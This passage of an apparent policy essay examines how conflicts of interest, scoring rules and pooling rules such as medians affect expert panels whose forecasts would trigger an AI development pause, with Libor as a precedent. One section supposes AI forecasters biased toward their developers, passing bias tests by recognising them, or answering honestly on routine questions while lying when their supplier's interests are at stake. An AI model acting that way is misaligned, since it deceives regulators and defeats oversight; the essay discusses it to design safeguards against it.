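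The letter suggests that developers don't simply oppose restrictions. Critics explained it as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. The AI Daily Brief listed this charge first among those against the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that critics see such letters as an attempt by established companies to "raise the drawbridge" against newcomers, but adds that nobody has proved this motive. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky complained more simply that the companies "could just stop".

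A company could stop alone, but it would lose customers to those that carry on. Its managers might sincerely prefer an industry-wide pause to no pause, but prefer no pause to stopping alone. Such a company would favour a trigger that covered the whole industry and oppose one that covered only itself.

The capture charge is strongest when the triggered action is a safeguard that some companies already have. Those companies give up little, while their rivals must spend money and time to adopt it. Karpf says that Amodei wants the government to require all companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic also proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. A company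 that expects to pass such tests might gain from the rule.

Restrictions have also affected companies unevenly. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. While the two Anthropic models were unavailable, competitors had a chance to win Anthropic's customers. A competitor's employee on a panel judging those models would have had a financial reason to call them dangerous.

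Developers also take different positions in public. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists rival statements from one week in July. Nvidia's chief executive rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter praising open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing instead. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

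An employer's name is a poor guide to an employee's opinion. By Andrew Trask's count, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed the letter on the first day. The count uses LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. The signers also wanted different things. One OpenAI employee wrote that they were not "in favor of stopping", while another, Leo Gao, wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Pause advocates disagreed as well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, called the letter progress but thought it badly understated the danger.

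The letter is weak evidence of how its signers would forecast on a panel, because signing it did not commit any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". In September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed pacing, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a model that would be delayed as a result. An employee who supports slowing down in principle may still hesitate to give a forecast that would stop her own team's training run next week.

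### Whether a sincere belief is an interest

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says about the risks but puts his commercial ambitions first. If a forecaster has no commercial ambitions, only a strong belief that AI is dangerous, it would be odd to call that belief an interest, since the panel exists to collect beliefs about risk.

But beliefs do affect what people want. The advocate on the invented panel who puts the risk at 19% thinks a pause is well worth having, and if she expects others to answer too low, she has a reason to say 40%. The independent who believes 15% has a similar reason to exaggerate. The independent who believes 5% thinks a pause would be a waste, and he has a similar reason to say 0%. If wanting the right policy counts as an interest, everyone who cares about the result has one, and the term stops being useful.

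One way to tell an interest from a belief is to ask what a forecaster would want if the belief changed. Suppose the advocate and the independent who puts the risk at 15% both lowered their estimates to 1%. If the independent would then stop supporting a pause, he had only a belief. If the advocate would still want one, because she worries about jobs or dislikes the power of AI companies, she has an interest. So does an employee who would oppose a pause even if he thought the risk was 50%.

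People may not know how they would answer, or may not answer honestly. Their public record helps a little. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, a year after writing that they could not compete with the best humans. He also disclosed that he had been working with a company that makes AI forecasters. His change of mind shows that not everyone sticks to their past statements, but he has a stake in the new view.

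### Evidence that stakes bend forecasts

An interest can also change what people sincerely believe, and some of the best evidence comes from government budgets. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. Governments have a reason to be optimistic because forecasting a healthy budget reduces the need to cut spending or raise taxes.

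| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Frankel suggests that the bias grows with the forecast horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, forecasts of unprecedented AI disasters should leave plenty of room for it too.

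The closest parallel to a forecast trigger is the Stability and Growth Pact, which limits the budget deficits of countries that use the euro to 3% of GDP. Frankel found that budget forecasts two years ahead were about 0.9% of GDP more optimistic in countries under the pact than in the others. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could have been due to chance. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later paper on Frankel's Harvard website, reports that most euro countries with deficits above 3% forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below that limit.

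Countries that adopt a rule may differ from countries that don't in ways that also affect their forecasts. The United States and Britain, which do not use the euro, had large biases of about 3% of GDP three years ahead. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were on average too pessimistic about their budgets. The bias was also worse during booms, when an honest forecaster might expect good times to last.

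But one comparison does suggest that incentives mattered. In the five years before joining the euro, countries' growth forecasts were over-optimistic but their budget forecasts were not. Frankel argues that countries had nothing to gain from an over-optimistic budget forecast, because admission depended on the actual budget. Chile, which set up institutions in 2000 to protect its forecasts from political pressure, avoided over-optimism even in booms.

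This evidence doesn't show how many officials lied and how many talked themselves into optimism. The difference may not matter much for the design of a trigger, since the forecast compared with the threshold is wrong either way. But because people can sincerely believe a biased forecast, an employee's sincerity is not enough to show that her shares haven't affected hers.

### Trading on AI events

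Prediction markets now offer contracts on AI companies' product launches and share values, and some insiders appear to have used them. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on such markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. WIRED also reported that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the launch of OpenAI's web browser in the 40 hours before it happened. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* gives a wider count of 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events, held in 60 accounts whose owners nobody has identified.

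In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual rankings. The case did not involve AI forecasts. He allegedly staked about $2.75 million under a pseudonym and made about $1.2 million, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). Within weeks a leading platform announced that it would require some users to verify their employer before trading in riskier markets.

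OpenAI's rule forbids employees to use its confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". This protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't stop an employee from holding contracts bought using only public information and profiting from a forecasting panel's decision.

Ordinary bets on a launch date reward accuracy, and an insider who makes them may even push the price closer to the truth. Bets create a bad incentive when the trader can affect the outcome, for example by delaying the launch, or when the triggered commitment can affect it. A contract on whether the government will order a pause is an obvious case. A less obvious one is a forecaster who has bet that a serious AI incident will happen within a year. A pause would make the incident less likely and his contracts less valuable, so he has a reason to give the panel a *low* forecast, while someone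 who has bet against the incident has a reason to give a high one.

Shares are usually a much larger stake than bets. In early November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance that the company would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it first sold shares to the public. They had traded $319,365 on the question. One percent of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, about 47,000 times the amount traded. A disclosure rule that covered event contracts but not employee shares would therefore leave out most of the money at stake.

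### When the forecaster is an AI model

AI models might seem to be a way around human interests if they forecast well enough. They have improved quickly, but in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill, still trailed superforecasters. Its Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

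By July 2026 AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Google DeepMind's entry was 0.14, which means that if it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a shortfall at least that large would occur about one time in seven. This is consistent with parity but does not prove it. Cassi's system was also the first from any AI company to outrank the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

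The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this estimate and adds that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, without the discussion and updating that make them better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they were given. A panel forecasting an obscure AI disaster may have no market price to copy.

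A more recent comparison found a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 round of a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a difference far too small to tell from chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

General forecasting skill may not carry over to the questions a trigger depends on. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen *if* some policy goes ahead. Abaluck's questions are all conditional. Alexander also notes that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics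 that year, and it did. Forecasters who underestimate AI may trigger a pause too late even if they have no stake in the result.

Replacing human forecasters with models also shifts the interest in the forecast to the models' developers. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, would both be subject to a pause in frontier development. Specialist forecasting companies have the same problem because their systems are usually frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude with added software, as Astral Codex Ten explains. A developer could train its model to give lower estimates of AI risk, either deliberately or by accident if the training rewarded answers that matched the company's public position. The forecast would still look calm and well argued, so the regulator might have no way to detect the bias.

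Abaluck suggests using evaluators from several sources. This helps when a trigger would stop one company, because rivals' models may be biased in opposite directions. It helps much less when the trigger would pause the whole industry and cost all the suppliers money, because averaging does not remove a bias that the models share. The regulator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that the supplier could not change it later. But the developer of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would gain if only American companies paused.

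A regulator could test whether a forecasting model favours its own developer. It might describe the same training run to the model twice, once as its developer's work and once as a rival's, and compare the two forecasts. A large difference would be a good reason to reject the model. A small difference would be a weaker reason to trust it, since the model might recognise the test or underestimate the risk from every company equally.

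### What a disclosure form should ask

Studies of AI risk often disclose little about their forecasters' interests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to its statement of competing interests, some of the experts may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The study relies on anonymity and on reporting only combined answers to limit the effect. Anonymity can free people to disagree with their employer, but it does not stop anyone from shifting an average, and it prevents readers from checking whether those with a stake answered differently. That may be acceptable in a survey, but a government that planned to stop an industry when the forecast risk reached 10% would need to know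 more about the forecasters' interests.

A form based on the test of interest would ask each forecaster:

1. Who has employed, paid or funded you in the past three years, and where have you applied for work or money since?
2. What shares, options or investments do you and your household hold in AI companies and their suppliers, and roughly how much would each gain or lose if the action went ahead? (Ordinary index funds could be exempt below a set value.)
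3. Would the action cost your employer or funder more than its competitors, or less?
4. Do you hold any event contracts on the incident, the action or the companies involved?
5. Does your work depend on permission from a company that the forecast could affect?
6. What have you said publicly about the risk and about the action, and when?
7. If you came to think the risk was far below the threshold, would you still want the action? If you came to think it was far above, would you still oppose it?

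The person submitting an AI model should say who trained it, who can alter it, who pays for it, and whether the supplier has seen the questions.

Forecasters should fill in the form before they see the question's threshold or one another's answers, and update it whenever their jobs or holdings change. An administrator can verify employers and shareholdings but can do little to check the answers to the seventh question, so those answers should carry less weight.

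Publishing every form in full would discourage some of the people a panel most needs. *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's first-day list, records 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134, even though many of their own executives had signed. The administrator could keep names and exact sums private, and publish each group's pooled forecast alongside the size and direction of its members' stakes.

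## Why rewards for accuracy do not stop an interested forecaster

A disclosure form can show that a forecaster would lose $10 million in a pause, but it doesn't make her answers more honest. If she is paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, lying loses her money on average, but the loss is very small, and people in AI often have a large stake in the decision.

### What a lie costs

An interested forecaster's payoff is her accuracy reward plus the value of the decision to her. Suppose she believes that the chance of an incident is *p* and reports *r*. By the formula in the first section, a false report costs her an average of (*r* − *p*)² of a Brier point. Let *K* be what a full point is worth in dollars, and *V* what she gains if there is no pause. Lying pays when

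*V* × (increase in the chance of no pause) > *K* × (*r* − *p*)².

Suppose an AI developer's employee believes the probability is 8% but reports 1%. The lie lowers her expected score by 0.07² = 0.0049 of a point, or $49 if a full point is worth $10,000. If avoiding the pause is worth $10 million to her, she gains on average by lying if the lie has more than about a 5-in-a-million chance of changing the decision. Few employees have that much at stake, but for the one in the previous section whose shares would fall by $400,000, a chance of about 1 in 8,000 is enough. Pause advocates have the same kind of incentive to exaggerate. One who believes 14% and reports 40% loses an expected $676, which is small compared with the value to her of a policy she may have spent years campaigning for.

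The $49 is an average. If no incident happens, which the employee thinks is 92% likely, her lie of 1% earns her an extra $63. If an incident does happen, the lie costs her $1,337.

If the lie has a 10% chance of preventing the pause, it is worth $1 million to her, and the sponsor would have to raise the reward to about $204 million per Brier point to make honesty more profitable. An honest forecaster who said 8% would then owe about $173 million if the incident happened. Abaluck suggests that AI companies could run internal prediction markets and give employees seed money they must trade with. This would probably get people trading, but a few thousand dollars of seed money does little to offset $400,000 in shares.

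### Why the threshold matters

A lie helps an interested forecaster only if it changes the decision. On the invented panel of ten, an employee who says 1% instead of 8% lowers the mean by 0.7 percentage points. The threshold is 10%, so she prevents the pause only if the mean would otherwise be between 10% and 10.7%. The panel's honest mean is 11.1%, so her lie alone would not prevent the pause. If both employees said 1%, the mean would be 9.8% and there would be no pause.

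She has to guess the other answers. Suppose her uncertainty about the honest mean follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| Honest mean she expects | Chance that her lie prevents the pause | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | $1.8 million | $49 |
| 15% | 0.16% | $16,000 | $49 |
| 17% | 0.0012% | $120 | $49 |
| 20% | Less than one in a billion | Less than a cent | $49 |

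The temptation to misreport is very strong when the pooled forecast is near the threshold, and disappears only when the pooled forecast is nearly twice the threshold. A forecaster less sure of her colleagues' answers would still be tempted beyond that point.

European budget forecasts seem to show this pull. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* compares euro governments' deficit forecasts with private forecasts for the same countries. Before the financial crisis, the governments rarely forecast a deficit above the 3% limit. Neither the private forecasts nor the actual deficits showed such a break at 3%. General optimism would have made all the official forecasts rosier, but it wouldn't explain a gap exactly at the limit. These officials were not paid by Brier score, so the episode is evidence about thresholds and not about scoring rules.

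### Safeguards that tighten gradually

Under an all-or-nothing trigger, the whole $10 million depends on whether the pool falls above or below 10%. A designer could instead tighten the safeguards as the forecast rises, from none at 5% to a full pause at 15%. Suppose the employee's losses rise in proportion, by $1 million for each percentage point. Her lie still lowers the pool by 0.7 points, so it saves her $700,000 wherever the pool falls well inside that range. That is less than half of what she could expect from the same lie under an all-or-nothing trigger, but it no longer depends on luck.

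So a gradual response spreads out the temptation to misreport but does not remove it. To keep the forecaster within one percentage point of the truth, the sponsor would have to make each Brier point worth $500 million.

The gradual rule's real advantage is that each lie does less damage. If both employees on the panel answer 0%, the pooled forecast falls from 11.1% to 9.6%. That cancels the pause under the all-or-nothing rule. Under the gradual rule it reduces the safeguards from 61% of full strength to 46%, which is bad but leaves most of that protection in place.

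But some actions don't come in degrees. A company can limit the computing power it uses for a training run, but it can't expect 46% of a security system to keep out 46% of spies. It also can't easily plan around rules that change with every forecast. And if a forecast of 12% justifies a full pause, a smaller response gives up some worthwhile protection. Fixed steps at, say, 5%, 10% and 15% would be easier to administer, though each step would itself be a small threshold.

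### Paying a forecaster not to care

Perhaps the designer can cancel the forecaster's stake instead of trying to outweigh it with rewards for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between the park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will rent the hall if that chance is above some level. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and might get a small kickback, so he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

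Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which bases the forecaster's payment on the decision as well as the forecast and the outcome. In the simplest version, if the mayor chooses the park when the forecaster would have preferred the hall, she pays him the value of the benefit he lost. This removes his reason to exaggerate but gives him no reason to be accurate, so the mayor should add an ordinary accuracy reward. Boutilier proves that honesty is the forecaster's best strategy exactly when his payment is a proper scoring rule minus his own benefit from the decision.

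The sponsor could pay the AI employee the usual accuracy reward, plus $10 million if there is a pause. She would then get $10 million either way, from her shares or from the sponsor, and only the accuracy reward would depend on her answer. The sponsor could instead charge her $10 million if there is no pause, which has the same effect on her incentives and costs the sponsor nothing. But nobody would volunteer for that panel, so it would work only if the government could force people to join.

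The forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as she trusts the sponsor to deduct whatever benefit she gets from the resulting decision. Boutilier notes that keeping the threshold secret would weaken the temptation to lie even without any compensation, because she couldn't tell how large a lie she needed. But secrecy wouldn't remove the temptation, and the public would find it hard to enforce a promise to act at a secret level.

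But the designer must know what each decision is worth to the forecaster in each possible outcome. An employee may lose $10 million from a pause if AI would have been safe, but much less if an incident would have ruined her company anyway. She also has a reason to exaggerate her losses. If she would really lose $10 million but persuades the sponsor that she would lose $15 million, a pause makes her $5 million richer, so she now wants to overstate the risk.

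Boutilier proves that if the designer knows each of these values only to within a range of δ dollars, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the designer estimates every value in the same way, for instance by always taking the middle of the range. In that case, since a lie costs *K*(*r* − *p*)², she will never misreport by more than the square root of δ/*K*. With a range of $100,000 and a Brier point worth $10,000, the square root is above 3, which is no limit because probabilities only go up to 1. To hold her within two percentage points, a Brier point would have to be worth $250 million.

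More reassuringly, Boutilier also notes that lies are most tempting near the threshold, where pausing and carrying on are about equally good if the threshold is well chosen. In the first section's example, where a $10 billion pause would certainly prevent $100 billion of damage, wrongly skipping the pause costs society an expected $1.1 billion when the risk is 11.1% and $20 billion when it is 30%. The sponsor can save money by making the accuracy reward steep around the threshold and shallow elsewhere, because a lie that doesn't change the decision does no harm.

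None of this makes it practical to offset an AI company's stake. If a pause took 20% off the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what traders expected Anthropic to be worth, the payment needed to offset its loss would be $300 billion, three times the damage in the example. An error of 1% in valuing the company would leave it with a $15 billion incentive to lie. Boutilier accepts that compensation isn't worthwhile when the forecaster has as much at stake as the decision-maker, and recommends using experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision-maker's.

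Larger panels also cost more. In an ordinary market run by a scoring rule, each forecaster pays the one before, so the sponsor pays only the last. Boutilier finds no way to keep this saving when forecasters care about the decision, because each of them could change that decision. The sponsor's subsidy therefore grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

### Misleading forecasts without a stake

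Even a forecaster who doesn't care about the decision may have a reason to mislead, because the decision can affect how much she earns for accuracy. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 for a decision-maker who asks for the chance of success under each option and always picks the option with the best forecast. As Chen, Gao and colleagues explain in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best in that case. Nobody finds out what would have happened under the rejected options, so nobody can score the forecasts about them.

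Suppose a regulator must choose between two safety plans and will adopt the one with the lower forecast risk. The current forecasts are 30% for plan A and 9% for plan B. A new forecaster believes A's risk is 10% and agrees with the 9% for B. The regulator pays her for improving the forecast of whichever plan it adopts, at $10,000 a Brier point. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the regulator adopts B, whose forecast she hasn't improved, and she earns nothing. If she reports 10% for A but raises B's forecast to 11%, the regulator adopts A, and she can expect to earn (0.30 − 0.10)² × $10,000 = $400. The public then gets the plan she believes is riskier, and nobody can check her forecast for B because B was never adopted.

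A later forecaster with the same beliefs could expect only $4 for correcting B's forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports that in some cases there is no reward for correcting the lie. It also describes simulations in which software agents learned to forecast by trial and error. Most learned to give much the same reports as they did under a rule that rewards honesty, but some learned manipulations like those Othman and Sandholm had predicted. An AI evaluator trained to maximise its score might therefore learn to mislead a regulator without anyone intending it.

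The regulator can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by giving every option some chance of being selected. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the regulator must then sometimes choose an option that looks worse. Pause triggers raise a related problem, because a high forecast can trigger a pause that prevents the forecast event, leaving no outcome to score the forecast against.

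### Reputation and repeated forecasts

Forecasters may care about their reputation as well as any one payment, since someone who expects to work as a forecaster for twenty years won't want to look dishonest or foolish. This is a good argument about weather forecasters, who make hundreds of forecasts a year and rarely have a stake in the outcome. Reputation may well be enough to keep a professional forecaster with no AI shares honest.

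The incentive to forecast accurately is much weaker for rare disasters. An employee who believes the risk is 8% but reports 1% expects to look more accurate than her honest colleagues 92% of the time. Even if the incident happens, she can say that one-in-a-hundred events do occur, and nobody can prove that this was not one of them.

A longer record of forecasts helps less than one might expect. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who repeatedly makes forecasts for a decision-maker. The decision-maker trusts her as long as she passes a calibration test, which checks whether events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. They prove that she can pass the test and still influence the decisions by replacing high and low forecasts with a single number in between.

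For example, suppose the real monthly risk of some less serious AI incident is 4% in half the months and 14% in the other half, and that a forecast of 10% or more triggers a restriction. An honest forecaster would trigger it half the time. Someone who said 9% every month would never trigger it, yet she would be perfectly calibrated, because the incident happens in 9% of months.

Her Brier score would worsen by only 0.0025 a month on average. Even with an honest and equally well-informed forecaster for comparison, it would take about 500 months to distinguish the gap clearly from luck. Serious incidents are rarer still, and the industry changes every few months, so conditions would not stay the same throughout a 40-year test.

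A forecaster can also exploit a good reputation for gain, at the risk of losing it. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had argued that they would never risk their reputations by being lax. In the model, this is true only if an agency earns enough of its income from work other than rating complex products. When rating these products becomes a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation inflates its ratings every time.

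An AI forecaster could do the same by answering a hundred routine questions honestly and lying on the one whose answer might stop its supplier. This is a problem for Abaluck's plan to test evaluators on release dates and benchmark scores, because those questions can show whether an evaluator is skilled but give little evidence of how it will behave when its supplier has billions of dollars at stake.

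Governments' budget forecasts suggest that making forecasts repeatedly isn't enough to stop an interested forecaster from biasing them. In 2000, according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, the Greek government predicted a deficit below 2% of GDP after one year, below 1% after two, and a surplus after three. The deficit turned out to be between 4% and 5%. The government made similar forecasts every year for the next ten years.

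### Whether other forecasters can correct the lie

Members of a panel that averages sealed answers cannot respond to a colleague's lie, but traders in a prediction market can. Anyone who thinks an interested trader has pushed the price too low can buy at that price and expect a profit. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Hanson and others in which half the traders earned extra money when prices were high. These traders tried to raise the price, but the others expected this and offset it, and prices stayed as accurate as before.

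Chen and colleagues consider a vaccine maker trading in a market that the government uses to decide how much flu vaccine to buy. They find that if everyone knows how much the company would gain from a high forecast, it can in many cases make its private evidence believable by pushing the price so far that a bluff would not have been worthwhile. The other traders can then learn what the company knows, although the same model also has outcomes in which its trades reveal little or nothing. But if traders aren't sure whether the company has a stake, and the stake could be large, it can't earn their full trust even when it is telling the truth. This is another reason to publish the size of forecasters' stakes.

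Correction may also be slow. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models what happens after someone deliberately moves a price. In the model, later traders push the price back, but more slowly as it approaches its old level, and some of the change can last because traders treat the new price as information. Markets with more traders are harder to manipulate in the model, so a market on an obscure AI disaster, which may attract few traders, could be easier to manipulate.

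*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from markets that strictly limit how much each person can bet. Without such limits, a developer with $300 billion at stake could find it worthwhile to lose $1 billion holding down the forecast.

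## Excluding, down-weighting or limiting interested forecasters

Rewards for accuracy are usually too small to change what an interested forecaster reports, and compensating her for her stake costs too much. The designer can instead reduce her influence on the pooled forecast by leaving her out, giving her answer less weight, or choosing a pooling rule under which extreme answers have little effect.

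### The panel of ten under six rules

On the invented panel, a pooled forecast of 10% or more triggers a pause. When everyone answers honestly, the six independents give forecasts between 5% and 15%, the two developer employees give 7% and 8%, and the two pause advocates give 14% and 19%. Suppose both employees lie and say 1%, and both advocates then retaliate by saying 60%.

| Pooling rule | Everyone honest | Employees say 1% | Advocates also say 60% |
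|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.1% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one answer from each end | 10.9% | 9.8% | 15.5% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two answers from each end | 10.8% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Mean, with each interested pair sharing one vote | 10.9% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Median | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Mean of the six independents | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The plain mean does worst. The employees' lie blocks the pause, and the advocates' lie brings it back with plenty to spare.

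Advocates can also shift the mean much further by lying than employees can. The mean would fall by only 1.5 points if both employees said 0%, but it would rise by 16.7 points if both advocates said 100%. When the honest answers are low, a mean is much more vulnerable to people who exaggerate the risk than to people who play it down. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would reverse the problem, because a single answer of 0% would make the pooled forecast 0%.

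A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end doesn't trigger the pause, because it removes only one of the two employees' answers of 1%. It also keeps the honest 5%, which it would have dropped if nobody had lied. Dropping two from each end removes both false answers, and the pause goes ahead.

Down-weighting means counting some forecasters' answers less than others'. In the table, each interested pair shares one vote, so each of the four interested forecasters has half the weight of an independent one. That is just enough to stop the employees from preventing the pause, but the advocates can still add more than five points to the combined forecast.

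A cap on a whole group's weight is more useful when the group can add members. Suppose the developer gets eight more employees onto the panel, and all ten of its employees forecast 1%. They are now ten of the 18 members, so the median falls to 1%. If the developer's employees share one vote, the pooled forecast stays at 10.1%, however many of them join.

### How many captured members each rule can withstand

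A member is captured if she reports whatever serves her interest. The mean can't withstand even one captured member. With ten members and a threshold of 10%, one member who says 100% triggers the pause even if the other nine say 0%. A trimmed mean can withstand as many captured members as the number of answers it drops from each end. The median of ten answers can withstand four.

"Withstand" here means only that the pooled forecast stays within the range of the honest answers, which may not protect the decision. Suppose the independent forecaster who believes 12% secretly owns shares in a chipmaker and joins the two employees in saying 1%. Only three of the ten forecasters are then lying, but the median drops from 11% to 9%, so the pause is not triggered.

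Small panels are easier to capture. In 2023, Metaculus organised a workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, where professional forecasters and subject experts answered questions about possible futures. The published medians were based on only five or six answers per question on average. That is reasonable for a workshop, but if a pause had depended on one of those medians, three people acting together could have decided whether it happened.

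The median can also leave out a minority that happens to be right, because it is calculated the same way whether the minority is lying or knows something the others don't. If four of the ten members have seen alarming evidence and honestly say 90%, while the other six say 5%, the mean is 39% and the median is 5%.

### When a median makes honesty the best policy

A well-known theorem from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) supports using medians. Moulin considered groups that choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate, by asking each member for their ideal point. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it moves from that point in either direction.

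If the group chooses the median, nobody can gain by lying. A member whose ideal is above the median changes nothing by naming an even higher point, and naming a point below the median can only move the result further from her ideal. Moulin showed that medians are essentially the only rules with this property that also treat all members alike and never pick a point that everyone would agree to change. Before taking the median, the group may add some fixed ballots, which *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes as phantom voters.

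On a panel of ten, the usual median is the average of the two middle answers, which can reward a lie. The honest panel's middle answers are 10% and 12%. If the threshold were 11.5%, the forecaster who believes 12% could trigger the pause by saying 13%. Adding one phantom ballot at 0% makes eleven ballots, so the median becomes a single member's answer, in this case 10%. With a 10% threshold, the pause then happens only if at least six of the ten members say 10% or more. A designer can require a larger majority by adding more phantom ballots. With three at 0%, a pause would take seven members, and the honest panel has only six at 10% or more.

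The theorem is about what people want, but a forecast is supposed to report what they believe. For some forecasters this makes no difference. The independent who believes the risk is 15%, and wants a pause because of that belief, has a reason to exaggerate under the mean. She has no reason to do so under the median, when it is a single member's answer, because 15% is already above the threshold and answering 40% would have no more effect. So the median works well for people whose only "interest" is a sincere belief about the risk.

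The median protects much less against an employee who opposes a pause whatever the risk. Her ideal pooled forecast is 0%, and the median gives her no reason to report anything else. In Moulin's sense, that report is an honest vote because it states the outcome she prefers. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) shows how far preferences can depart from single peaks before some voters can gain by misreporting them. The limit depends on how the rule divides power among the voters. But this result also concerns honest reporting of preferences, and no result of this kind makes people report their beliefs.

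In the table, the median stayed at 11% because the employees' honest answers were already below it. Suppose instead that they have seen an unreleased model and believe the risk is 30%. If everyone is honest, the median is 13.5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the employees say 1%, the median falls to 11%. Their lie would prevent a pause if the threshold were 12%, but not if it were 10%. Forecasters can't shift the median by exaggerating an answer that stays on the same side of it, but employees who hide bad news can, because their answers move from above the median to below it.

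The lie can also be small. If the threshold is 10%, an employee who believes 30% can vote against the pause by reporting 9%, which looks like a reasonable forecast. At $10,000 per Brier point, reporting 9% instead of 30% costs her an expected $441, compared with $841 for reporting 1%.

### Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a trimmed mean of interested parties' answers. It was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, a panel of banks said what rate they could borrow at, and the administrator dropped the top and bottom quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. Loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used the average to set their payments.

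The banks on the panel had two reasons to misreport. A bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked as if it might be in trouble, which mattered greatly in 2008. Banks also held contracts whose value rose or fell with Libor. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) cites a calculation by Deutsche Bank that in September 2008 it stood to make or lose €68 million for every basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) the benchmark moved.

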